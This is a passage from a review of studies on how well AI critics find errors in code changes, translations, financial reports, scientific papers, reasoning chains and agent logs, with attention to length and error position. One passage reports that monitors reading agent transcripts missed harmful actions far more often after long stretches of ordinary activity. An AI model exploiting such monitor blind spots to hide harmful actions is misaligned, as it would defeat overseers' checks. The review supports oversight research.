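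*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested the effect of input length but not of error position. It had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, review 150 code changes. The F1 of the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fell from 0.66 on changes of fewer than 10 lines to 0.04 on changes of more than 150 lines.

This drop is weak evidence about the effect of length. The short changes mostly contained bugs planted by the researchers, while all the changes longer than 40 lines came from real projects. The answer key for the real changes also listed the lines altered by a repair as the location of the bug, although developers often tidy up unrelated code in the same change. One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, which makes a code review product, and the models used that product's instructions.

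*WitnessGym* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, although coding agents had to write a test that exposes each bug, not just find it. Every bug was an inverted condition, such as "if logged in" instead of "if not logged in". There were 100 test cases at each of four lengths of execution context, which is roughly the chain of code that runs on the way to the bug. The success rate of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 80% on the short cases to 52% on the long ones, and that of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points. A longer chain requires more steps of reasoning as well as more reading, so the agents may have understood the code but failed to build a test that reaches the bug.

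Position still affected some 2026 models in the maths tests by Zhang and colleagues, but the results varied too much between models to predict where a current model would miss bugs in code.

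## Errors in translations, financial reports and scientific papers

Models report fewer errors in a translation or research paper when they check it all at once than when they check it piece by piece. This is partly because a model tends to write a short list of findings however long the text is. In scientific papers, though, length seems to explain only a minority of the misses, because models still miss most of the errors when given only the relevant page. There is little evidence on how an error's position in these documents affects detection.

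### Long translations and short answers

Domhan and Zhu tested GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models on translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, in which human experts had marked the errors. The models had to list each error with its category and severity. Researchers add up the severities to score each translation, and use the scores to rank translation systems. On longer inputs, the models listed fewer errors, and the rankings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed less often with human rankings.

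Even the longest inputs filled only about 2% of GPT-4o's context window. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the answer's length matters as well as the text's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of findings when it reviewed a whole document at once, and about 1,000 in total when it reviewed the same document's segments separately. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of the responses were shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of errors would be an unusually long answer.

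A model that stops writing early can fail to report errors it has noticed. If a model notices every error but never lists more than ten, its recall is 100% on a text with eight errors and 25% on a text with 40.

The token counts don't prove that this happened, because a model that notices fewer errors also has less to write.

### Two fixes that worked and one that didn't

The first fix, focus sentence prompting, gives the model the whole source text and translation but has it check only one sentence per request. This made the number of reported errors much more stable across input lengths, especially for GPT-4o. On long documents, the reported errors also overlapped more with those human experts had marked.

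Adding a focus sentence doesn't shorten the input, so input length alone didn't prevent the models from recognising these errors. But a focus sentence also shows the model where to look, much as the question does in a needle test. The experiment therefore can't show whether, without a focus sentence, the model noticed the error but didn't report it, or never noticed it.

With focus sentences, a translation of 40 sentences needs 40 requests, each containing the full document, although providers can store the repeated part and charge less for it. The method also can't penalise a translator for leaving out a whole sentence, because the translation then has no matching sentence to focus on.

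The second fix was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on marked translations of all three lengths. The fine-tuned model listed a similar number of errors at every length, and its rankings stayed accurate. It listed fewer errors than the other methods on segments and single documents, so a longer list isn't always better.

Giving the model longer examples was the fix that failed. The usual prompt contains three examples of marked segments, which might teach the model to write short lists. Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five examples about as long as the text under review. The models listed only slightly more errors, and their rankings still got worse as the text got longer. If the models learned to give short answers in training, five examples weren't enough to change that.

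Long answers can also fail on tasks that do not involve judging errors. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of classical texts, had models match passages with their translations, which meant reproducing the whole English text in the answer. A single request recovered 71.5% of the matches in whole documents, compared with about 93% in chunks of around 850 words. In one case the model used all 65,536 of its allowed output tokens.

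### Longer lists of suspicions contain more of the errors

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to create 713 flawed machine learning papers, each with one planted error that undermined a main claim. Five models then had to list up to ten suspect passages per paper, starting with the most serious.

The table shows how often the planted error was among the first one, three or ten passages on the list.

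| Model | Median list length | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 9 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 4 to 5 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

DeepSeek and Gemini had found almost the same number of errors after naming three passages each. Over the full list, DeepSeek found nearly twice as many, mainly because Gemini usually stopped after four passages although it could have named ten. A test that allowed only three answers would not have shown this difference. The longer lists also contain more wrong guesses, which someone has to check.

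The percentages are probably lower than they would be for typical errors, because Xi and colleagues had models plant the errors and discarded any that the same model could later find. By the end of that step, they had discarded 93% of GPT-5's errors.

*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a review system of the same name that keeps a log while reading a paper and then writes its review. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, the system reported 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its log but left them out of its reviews.

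In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a looser link between the number of comments and the number of errors caught. The commercial tool Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30 errors, while GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments and caught 71. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments but caught only 66. Stronger models may write more comments because they detect more problems, so this comparison can't show that writing more comments improves detection. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions, which fits the difficulty models have with missing content.

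### How the financial errors were made

The financial test set by He and colleagues contains 973 documents with 4,123 inserted errors of 15 types. They chose documents published after February 2025 so that the texts couldn't have been in the models' training data. Financial experts supplied examples of real mistakes, and GPT-4o wrote similar ones into short fragments of each document.

They chose fragments according to the type of error. For impossible dates or misused terms, a fragment was part of a chapter. For calculation errors, it was a paragraph with more than three numbers. For contradictions, they merged neighbouring paragraphs that shared figures or terms, and sometimes joined distant ones, such as the first and last paragraphs of a document.

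GPT-4o then checked whether each error made sense in context, and three of five experts reviewed each remaining error. Because GPT-4o both wrote and filtered the errors, it may find them more easily than other models do. GPT-4o had the highest F1 on the main set, at 48%. GPT-5 did best on a separate set of 56 English documents, with a recall of 50%, but GPT-4o wasn't tested on that set.

He and colleagues also compared giving the models the whole document with giving them one chunk at a time, and asking about all types of error at once with asking about one type per request. Every request included a few examples. The table averages results from three open models, two of which they tested both with and without reasoning.

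| Input | Types per request | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | All | 28.5% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| Whole document | One | 36.7% | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| Chunks | All | 38.0% | 14.6% | 20.1% |
| Chunks | One | 29.4% | 32.2% | 28.9% |

He et al. conclude that whole documents work better because chunks hide contradictions between distant passages. The first and third rows don't fit this explanation well. In those rows, recall rose by more than nine points with chunks, and F1 fell only because the models made many more false reports.

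In the second row, the models read the whole document but wrote a separate answer for each type of error, and recall rose almost as much as it did with chunks. This is better evidence of why models miss errors, because several short answers recovered errors that one answer had left out, even though the input was no shorter. But asking about one type of error also narrows the search, so this result has the same ambiguity as the one with focus sentences.

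The last row combines both changes, so it should have the most reports, but its results are close to those of a single request on the whole document. Until someone explains this, the comparison is only moderate evidence for the effect of answer length.

### Scores by thirds of the document

He et al. divided each document into a beginning, middle and end, and scored the models on the errors in each third. The table gives the scores as percentages.

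| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 7.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
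| Average | 7.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

On average, the models did best on errors at the end and worst on those in the middle. The result for the end is the opposite of what Sovrano and colleagues found in code files. The advantage for errors at the end is fairly consistent across models, while the difference between the beginning and the middle is small on average. The exceptions are Qwen3-14B, the strongest model in the table, which did best at the beginning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did best in the middle. GPT-4o isn't included.

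The scores by thirds are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Qwen3-14B's overall recall was 37.5%, which can't be the average of three groups that are each below 23%. The scores by thirds must therefore come from different documents or a different scoring method, and He and colleagues don't say which.

The researchers meant to spread the errors evenly through each document, but they don't report whether each third had the same mix of types. Some types are much harder to detect than others. Qwen3-14B found 71% of impossible dates and 17% of conflicting clauses. If impossible dates replaced conflicting clauses as 10% of the errors in one third, the model's recall there would be about five points higher than in the other thirds, even if position had no effect. That difference is larger than the gap between the average scores for the end and the middle.

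Contradictions are also hard to assign to one position, because a contradiction between the first and last paragraphs belongs to both the first and last thirds of the document. He et al. explain the pattern by analogy with human memory, which favours the first and last items of a list. The analogy fits the averages but doesn't show that position caused them.

### Real errors in published papers

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes researchers make. Son and colleagues' test set, SPOT, contains only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, in a retraction notice or in reply to a critic. Of its 91 errors in 83 papers, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated images and 18 are mismatches between figures, tables and text. The papers average about 12,900 tokens and 17.5 images.

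The o3 model found 21.1% of the errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning each found 6.0%, and the open models found less than 2%.

In a single run, o3 found 18.4% of the errors, and in four runs it found 37.8% at least once. If it had the same 18.4% chance of finding every error in each run, it would have found about 56% in four runs. o3 was therefore able to find some of the errors it missed in a single run, but it had little or no chance of finding many others in any run.

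Son and colleagues ran their page-only test on five models and 36 cases. The table shows the change in precision and recall, in percentage points, when the models read a single page instead of the full paper.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.7 | +13.5 |
| o3 | +3.7 | +8.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.4 | −0.1 |

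Each case accounts for 2.8 points of recall, so Gemini found about five more errors, o3 found three more, and the other models found fewer than one more on average.

### How much of a miss is due to length

The page-only test allows a rough estimate. If a critic finds a share r of the errors in full papers and gains g when it sees only the relevant page, then

share of misses that disappear = g / (1 − r).

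Son and colleagues don't report r for the 36 cases alone. For o3 and Gemini, it was probably lower than in the whole set, because the 36 cases exclude equations and proofs, where both models did comparatively well. For Gemini, any value of r between 0 and its overall 10.1% puts the share between 13.5% and 15%. For o3, the same calculation gives 8.5% to 10.8%. By this estimate, the two strongest models would still have missed at least 85% of the errors they had missed in the full paper.

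The estimate could be too high or too low. Showing the model a single page reveals roughly where the error is and lets the model give a separate answer for that page, so some of the gain may not come from reading less text. But a page can leave out information the model needs to judge the error, and it is still much longer than a sentence, so length could matter within it.

Half of the errors outside equations and proofs were duplicated images, and neither o3 nor Gemini found any of these in the full papers. The share of errors found could therefore be higher for text alone.

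The misses on a single page look more like failures of knowledge or judgement. Experts who reviewed several papers found that o3 had questioned a correct calculation that depends on advanced mathematics rarely discussed online. It had also reported a contradiction in a chemistry paper between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M that the authors used, but the first figure was for the final mixture and the second was for the acid before mixing. Son and colleagues attribute this false alarm partly to length, because the paper explains the final concentration only once.

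On 48 cases that don't require figures, most models did better when they received only the text. GPT-4.1's recall, for example, rose from 0.5% to 8.4%. But recall fell from 34.6% to 25.7% for o3 and from 13.7% to 6.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that these two models had used the figures to understand the paper.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, also detected fewer errors when they saw a paper's figures as well as its text. The test used 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers, and most of the errors contradicted something else in the paper. Adding the figures lowered the share of errors found from 11% to 6% for Qwen and from 18% to 14% for Pixtral.

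An overseer who knows of an error that a critic missed can narrow down the cause with two more requests. In the first, the overseer gives the critic the whole document again but asks only about the flawed sentence. If the critic recognises the error, it had either overlooked the sentence or left it off the list. If it doesn't, the overseer gives it only the relevant page in the second request, which helps show whether length was the problem. Each request needs a few repetitions because single runs can vary a lot, as o3's results show.

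### Papers reviewed one passage at a time

Newer models find far more errors, and splitting the paper still helps them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. They compared a model reviewing the whole paper in a single request with the same model checking one passage at a time in a system called OpenAIReview. For each passage, OpenAIReview also gave the model the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims from earlier in the paper.

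The table gives recall on 24 papers. The last column applies the same formula as before, with g as the gain from splitting.

| Model | Whole paper | Passage by passage | Share of misses that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 36% |
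| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 21% |

Splitting the input into passages eliminated between a fifth and just over a third of the missed errors. This was a larger reduction than in the page-only test, even though the system wasn't told which passage contained the error. The reduction reflects more than shorter input, because OpenAIReview also gives the model a list of things to check in every passage and has it answer separately for each passage.

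Nguyen and colleagues think the main advantage of systems like this is that the model can make more comments. The averages they compare, 19 and 3.7 comments per paper, come from two different models. But the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also made more comments with OpenAIReview (about 13 per paper) than in a single request (3.7).

More comments don't guarantee more detected errors. A rival system called "coarse" also reviews sections separately, but an editing step then cuts the list to between five and ten comments. With DeepSeek, its recall was 20.7%, lower than that of a single request, although its lists were probably longer. The editing step may favour broad criticism over specific mistakes.

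The gains also depended on the type of error. With GPT-5.5, splitting raised recall from 67% to 85% for flaws in experiments and from 67% to 83% for false claims. For small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign, recall rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. These errors are local, so splitting should have helped most with them if input length was the reason they were missed. GPT-5.5 apparently missed about half of them for other reasons.

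One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without reasoning, which could matter a lot for equations. Also, some of the planted changes may not have been real errors. The researchers checked 40 by hand and judged 33 to be valid. The doubtful ones were mostly changes to numbers and false empirical claims.

The study didn't measure precision. In a public version of OpenAIReview, users who voted on comments liked 407 and disliked 283, and false alarms were the most common reason for a dislike. Only 2.5% of comments received a vote, so these votes are weak evidence about the rest.

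### Misses that length can't explain

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers, none longer than 20 pages, and measured how many each AI system detected. Every system read the same papers, so paper length can't explain the differences in their detection rates.

When asked only to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but GPT-5.5's only to 61.3%. Models therefore miss some errors because a request for a review doesn't lead them to check every number. Alharbi found a similar effect with the two older models, whose combined detection rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2% when the prompt included instructions to cross-check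 claims against results, tables and figures.

Other misses depend on what the model has learned or can calculate. Claude Code, which can run programs, found 91% of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, while the same Claude model with the same instructions but no tools found 79%. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves the cited papers and found 47% of misquoted sources. No other system found more than 27%. In machine learning papers, where the models seem to have learned the literature better, several systems found nearly 60% of such errors without having to retrieve anything.

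Even with these improvements, most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered copies of the papers. Comments on mathematics were the main source of false positives. The rate is for individual comments, so it isn't the share of error-free papers that a system flags.

### Where models find fault in a paper

None of these studies moved the same error to different places in a paper, so they can't show whether position affects detection. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compared human and AI reviews and found that models are more likely than people to criticise the appendix. It suggests that models give every line equal weight, while people treat the appendix as support for the main text.

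Appendices come last, so this finding counts against the idea that models generally ignore the end of a document. But the number of comments on a section doesn't measure recall, because a model could comment many times on a long appendix and still miss most of its errors.

Models can also concentrate on the wrong part of a paper. One algebraic geometry paper had been withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in its central arguments. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticised only Section 3, which Son and colleagues describe as the only part the gap didn't affect. This is a single paper, and the models may have chosen Section 3 because its calculations were easier to question.

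A proper test would need an error that could appear anywhere in a paper. Researchers could write a short, self-contained paragraph with an error such as percentages that add up to 110%, and place it in the introduction, the results or the appendix of otherwise identical papers. If recall changed with the placement, they could move whole sections to see whether the cause was the paragraph's position or the kind of text around it.

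## Mistakes in reasoning chains and agent logs

When a model solves a problem step by step or carries out a long task as an agent, most steps depend on earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later step wrong. Critics often detect that there is a mistake but identify the wrong step as its source, and they score lower on longer chains and logs. Part of this decline comes from how researchers score the answers.

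### How one mistake spreads

Suppose a model estimates the monthly ticket income of a railway line. The line runs 12 trains a day with 250 seats each, passengers fill half the seats, and a ticket costs £10. The model makes one mistake, in step 2.

| Step | The model's working | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 250 = 3,000 seats a day | 3,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 × 30 = 96,000 seats a month | 90,000 |
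| 3 | 96,000 ÷ 2 = 48,000 passengers | 45,000 |
| 4 | 48,000 × £10 = £480,000 | £450,000 |

The arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is right, but it starts from a wrong number. A critic that calculates the income independently gets £450,000, which shows that the solution is wrong. To find the cause, it has to mark step 1 as correct and step 2 as wrong. If it marks step 3 as the error, anyone who rechecks that step will find nothing to fix.

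The first error is also harder to locate the later it occurs, even for a critic that judges every step equally well, because the critic must judge more steps correctly. Suppose it judges each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. To locate a first error at step k, it must accept the k − 1 good steps before it and then reject step k, which has probability 0.9^k. That is 81% for an error at step 2, 59% at step 5 and 35% at step 10.

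Long error-free solutions pose the same problem, because this critic would wrongly flag at least one step in 65% of those with ten steps. Real critics don't judge steps independently, so these figures are only a guide. But they show that a fall in first-error accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a model judges late steps less accurately.

### First errors in maths solutions

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested error detection on 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from school to Olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and experts marked the first wrong step or recorded that there was none. The experts didn't mark later steps, because it is debatable whether a step is correct when its algebra is valid but it uses a wrong value of x from an earlier step.

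The F1 scores in the table are unusual because they combine accuracy on flawed solutions, where the critic must identify the step with the error, with accuracy on correct solutions, where it must report no error. A critic that flags every solution, or flags none, scores zero. The last row shows a process reward model, which scores each step instead of writing a critique.

| Model | School maths | Hardest problems | Average of four sets |
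|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Flawed solutions to the hardest problems had 8.6 steps on average, compared with 5.3 for school maths. The drop in scores is poor evidence that length makes errors harder to detect, though, because the mathematics is also far more difficult.

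Experts found the task hard too. Among the solutions to the hardest problems that Zheng and colleagues kept in the test, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 48% of the flawed solutions, while they agreed on 80% of the correct ones. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because even five experts couldn't agree, so the test probably leaves out many of the subtlest errors.

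Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the steps. On the hardest problems, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

### Chains of several thousand tokens

Reasoning models write much longer chains than these. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 such chains in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average about 4,400 tokens, and the longest has about 13,200. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and people marked the sections with errors. The critic models had to list all of those sections.

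In tests by He, Li and colleagues, the best critic, GPT-4 Turbo, had a recall of 57% and a precision of 37%. Critics such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did fairly well on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every critic's F1 was markedly lower at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. Those lengths fill only a small part of the models' context windows. The researchers didn't control for difficulty, and harder problems tend to need longer chains.

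The performance of process reward models varied less with length, which He, Li and colleagues attribute to the models scoring one section at a time. That would fit the idea that length harms a critic's performance less when it reads less text at once. However, the best of these models had an F1 of only 29%, and two scored about 3% or less, so some scores could not have fallen much.

The type of error could also explain part of the decline. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors but 23% on strategy errors, where the whole approach is wrong. Calculation errors can often be found by checking a small part of the chain, whereas detecting a bad strategy requires considering the whole problem. If longer chains contain more strategy errors, scores would fall with length even if the critics read every section equally well.

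Results on short solutions don't carry over to long chains. The model o1-mini was far ahead of the others on ProcessBench, but its recall on DeltaBench was 23%, less than half that of GPT-4 Turbo. Besides the difference in length, models must find only the first error in ProcessBench but all of them in DeltaBench, so a model that lists few errors would lose more on DeltaBench.

An overseer should also avoid using a model to check its own reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on chains it had written than on chains from other models.

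### Whether the critic can see the later steps

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested critics on two tasks, and an error's position mattered in one but not the other. GPT-4o inserted plausible errors into correct solutions to questions with images. In one task, critics received the full solution and the final answer and scored every step. In the other, they received the question and the steps so far and chose between a right and a wrong next step.

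When critics chose the next step, accuracy generally fell as the error moved from step 2 to step 10. When they scored a full solution, accuracy did not fall this way, and some models did better on later errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble choosing a step as the number of possible paths grows, but judge steps more confidently when they have more context.

The later steps may also help directly. In the railway example, a critic that can see the final income can compare it with its own estimate and work backwards, which a critic choosing the next step can't do. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two tasks used different examples and different measures. Late errors also occur only in long solutions, which probably belong to harder questions.

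MPBench also shows why raw scores exaggerate the difficulty of finding the first error. GPT-4o scored 51.2 at finding the first error and 74.4 at judging every step. But random guessing would score 9.1 and 50.0 on these tasks, so GPT-4o's lead over guessing was larger at finding the first error.

### A wrong step that doesn't spread

Position is easier to study when an error leaves the other steps intact. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of practical instructions. One task replaces a step of each procedure with a similar step from another procedure in the same category, and models must identify the wrong step. A second task removes a step, marks the gap and offers four candidates to fill it.

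The position where errors were easiest to detect depended on both the task and the model. Gemini 3 Flash found the wrong step 65% of the time when it came first and 77% when it came last. For the small model Qwen3 4B, the figures were 27% and 60%. On the missing-step task, Gemini did best when the missing step was in the middle (82%), while Qwen did best when it was at the start (39%).

Procedure length had no consistent effect either. Gemini's accuracy at finding the wrong step rose from 69% on four-step procedures to 80% on those with nine or more steps, although there were more steps to choose from. Qwen's accuracy fell from 51% at three steps to 43% at seven or eight.

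Rahmani and colleagues warn against reading these differences as evidence of a particular attention mechanism, because each position group contains different procedures of different lengths. The procedures are also short, with a median of four steps, so these results can't show what happens in an agent log with hundreds of steps.

### Labelling every step of an agent log

An agent acts through tools such as a search engine or a command line, and its log records each action and result. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Fan, Ye and colleagues had experts label each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 logs as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label is for steps that neither help nor harm, such as opening a web page that turns out to be missing. Once an agent makes a mistake, every step that depends on the mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

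The best of 20 critics, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of logs. For comparison, two experts working independently agreed on 89.1% of steps. The table breaks down Gemini's results by task source.

| Tasks | Average steps per log | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, questions about Wikipedia | 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
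| GAIA, research questions | 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL, tool use | 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

As the logs got longer, Gemini labelled more steps correctly but located fewer first errors. The rule about dependent steps can produce this pattern. If steps 3 to 10 of a ten-step log are wrong, a critic that flags only steps 4 to 10 labels nine of the ten steps correctly but gets no credit for locating the first error.

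Fan and colleagues suspect that the consequences of an early mistake make its origin harder to identify. They may be right, but the gap between the two scores doesn't prove it, because a critic must judge several steps correctly in a row to locate the first error.

DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning located the first error in 66% of the customer service logs but 49% of the GAIA logs, which are about half as long, so length alone doesn't explain the differences between tasks. Agents in the customer service logs also tended to go wrong late, often by breaking a company policy, while many errors in the two question-answering sets came at the first step.

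The 65.8% includes error-free logs in which the critic correctly found no error, so it isn't recall. This scoring helps critics that rarely report errors. A small Llama model labelled only 44% of the HotPotQA steps correctly, yet its first-error score was 58%, probably because many of those logs contain no errors.

Whether a critic should mark steps that build on an error as wrong depends on how well it finds errors. Fan and colleagues had critics choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA task. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode chose a correct attempt 64% of the time when it marked those steps as wrong, and 51% when it judged each step separately. Without reasoning, the same model did slightly better when it judged steps separately.

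### Finding the step that made a run fail

A log can contain many mistakes that don't affect the outcome. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their test set, Who&When, has 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling them and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

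GPT-4o searched for the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it flagged, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the error. The table shows how often it named the exact step when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Logs of up to 10 steps | Logs of 5 to 130 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
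| One step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |

On the shorter logs, every method did worse than guessing. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 58 longer logs, so the best method found about five decisive steps and the worst found two.

Reading the whole log was better for identifying the responsible agent, with 53% accuracy on the longer logs, compared with 33% for reading one step at a time. It also gave an answer within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases. An overseer could use such an answer to decide which part of a log to read, though a range of five steps either way covers most of a short log.

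Zhang, Yin and colleagues also divided the longer logs into five groups, from 5–17 steps up to 93–130 steps. Accuracy fell with length for all three methods and was close to zero in the longest group. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since a random guess is right 9% of the time in a log of 11 steps and less than 1% in one of 110. Each group has only about a dozen logs.

Reading one step at a time lost the most accuracy as logs grew, possibly because this method stops at the first step it flags. A critic that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has only an 8% chance of reaching step 50.

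Newer models and methods do better on the same logs. *FALAT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 named the exact step in 38.8% of the shorter logs and 18.9% of the longer ones. The paper's own method, which follows dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% and 29.1%.

Who&When Pro, a larger successor described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids the uncertain labels. Its creators inserted one controlled error into each successful run, so the location of the error is known. They kept only the runs that then failed, which left 12,326 logs. Researchers could use the same method to vary error position and log length separately.

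### Scoring well without reading the log

Some attribution scores depend more on where the labels fall than on how well the critic finds errors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents that mostly failed by giving up. By convention, such a failure is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the log. Always choosing the last step, regardless of what the log contained, was correct 67% to 96% of the time.

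They also replayed the failed runs to find the first action after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 of 596 failures had such an action. In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped. On the 66, always naming the last step did about as well as chance.

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best simple rule (always naming the first, middle or last step) from a critic's accuracy. After this correction, the methods they tested did no better than the rule on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems still clearly beat it on other test sets. The same correction would help with position effects in general, because a critic that tends to name late steps will seem good at finding late errors in any test where most errors come late.

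### Several errors in one log

Debugging an agent usually means finding all its mistakes. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 logs, nearly six per log, from agents that had researched questions on the web or tried to fix software bugs. Models then had to locate each error and assign it to one of more than 20 categories. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on the two tasks combined.

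The score is low partly because a critic gets no credit for finding an error but choosing the wrong category. Length probably contributes too. Some logs are too long for the models' context windows, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the bug-fixing logs are much longer than the research ones. A complete answer also takes up much of a model's maximum output length, which disadvantages models that tend to stop after a few findings. Deshpande and colleagues found that models did better when they reasoned for longer.

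### Noticing that a run failed at all

Martin and Roger (May 2026) found that frontier models reading agent transcripts missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of ordinary activity.

Even in much shorter logs, a critic can fail to tell success from failure. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each of 660 customer service runs had failed, and it answered yes for 99% of them. About 90% of the runs had failed, so its precision was about 90% even though its answers carried almost no information. Its confidence in each answer didn't help either, since a failed run received a higher suspicion score than a successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

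The text often gave no sign of the failure. An agent that has given up and one that has finished can both end with the same polite message, and the difference appears only in the company's database. Failed runs tended to be longer, so ranking runs by number of steps alone placed a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time. A critic that reacts only to length could therefore appear to detect failures.

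The best single-signal detector used the agent's hidden states instead of the text, so it needs access to the agent's internals. It measured how far these states were from those recorded in successful runs, and ranked failures above successes 79% of the time, or 62% for runs with no tool errors. Naagarajan and Streif set it to flag 10% of successful runs. At that setting, if 1 run in 20 failed, at most about a third of its warnings would be right. They recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

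## Models that grade and criticise long answers

Models also check long answers by grading them or writing critiques. In one test, a model that wrote its verdicts missed more errors as answers grew longer, while a model that gave only scores did best on errors near the end. Newer critics catch far more bugs than those from 2024, but they still miss more in larger code changes. When a critic reports no errors, the chance that one remains depends heavily on the critic's recall, so relying on recall measured on short answers can make long answers look much safer than they are.

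### Two kinds of reward model

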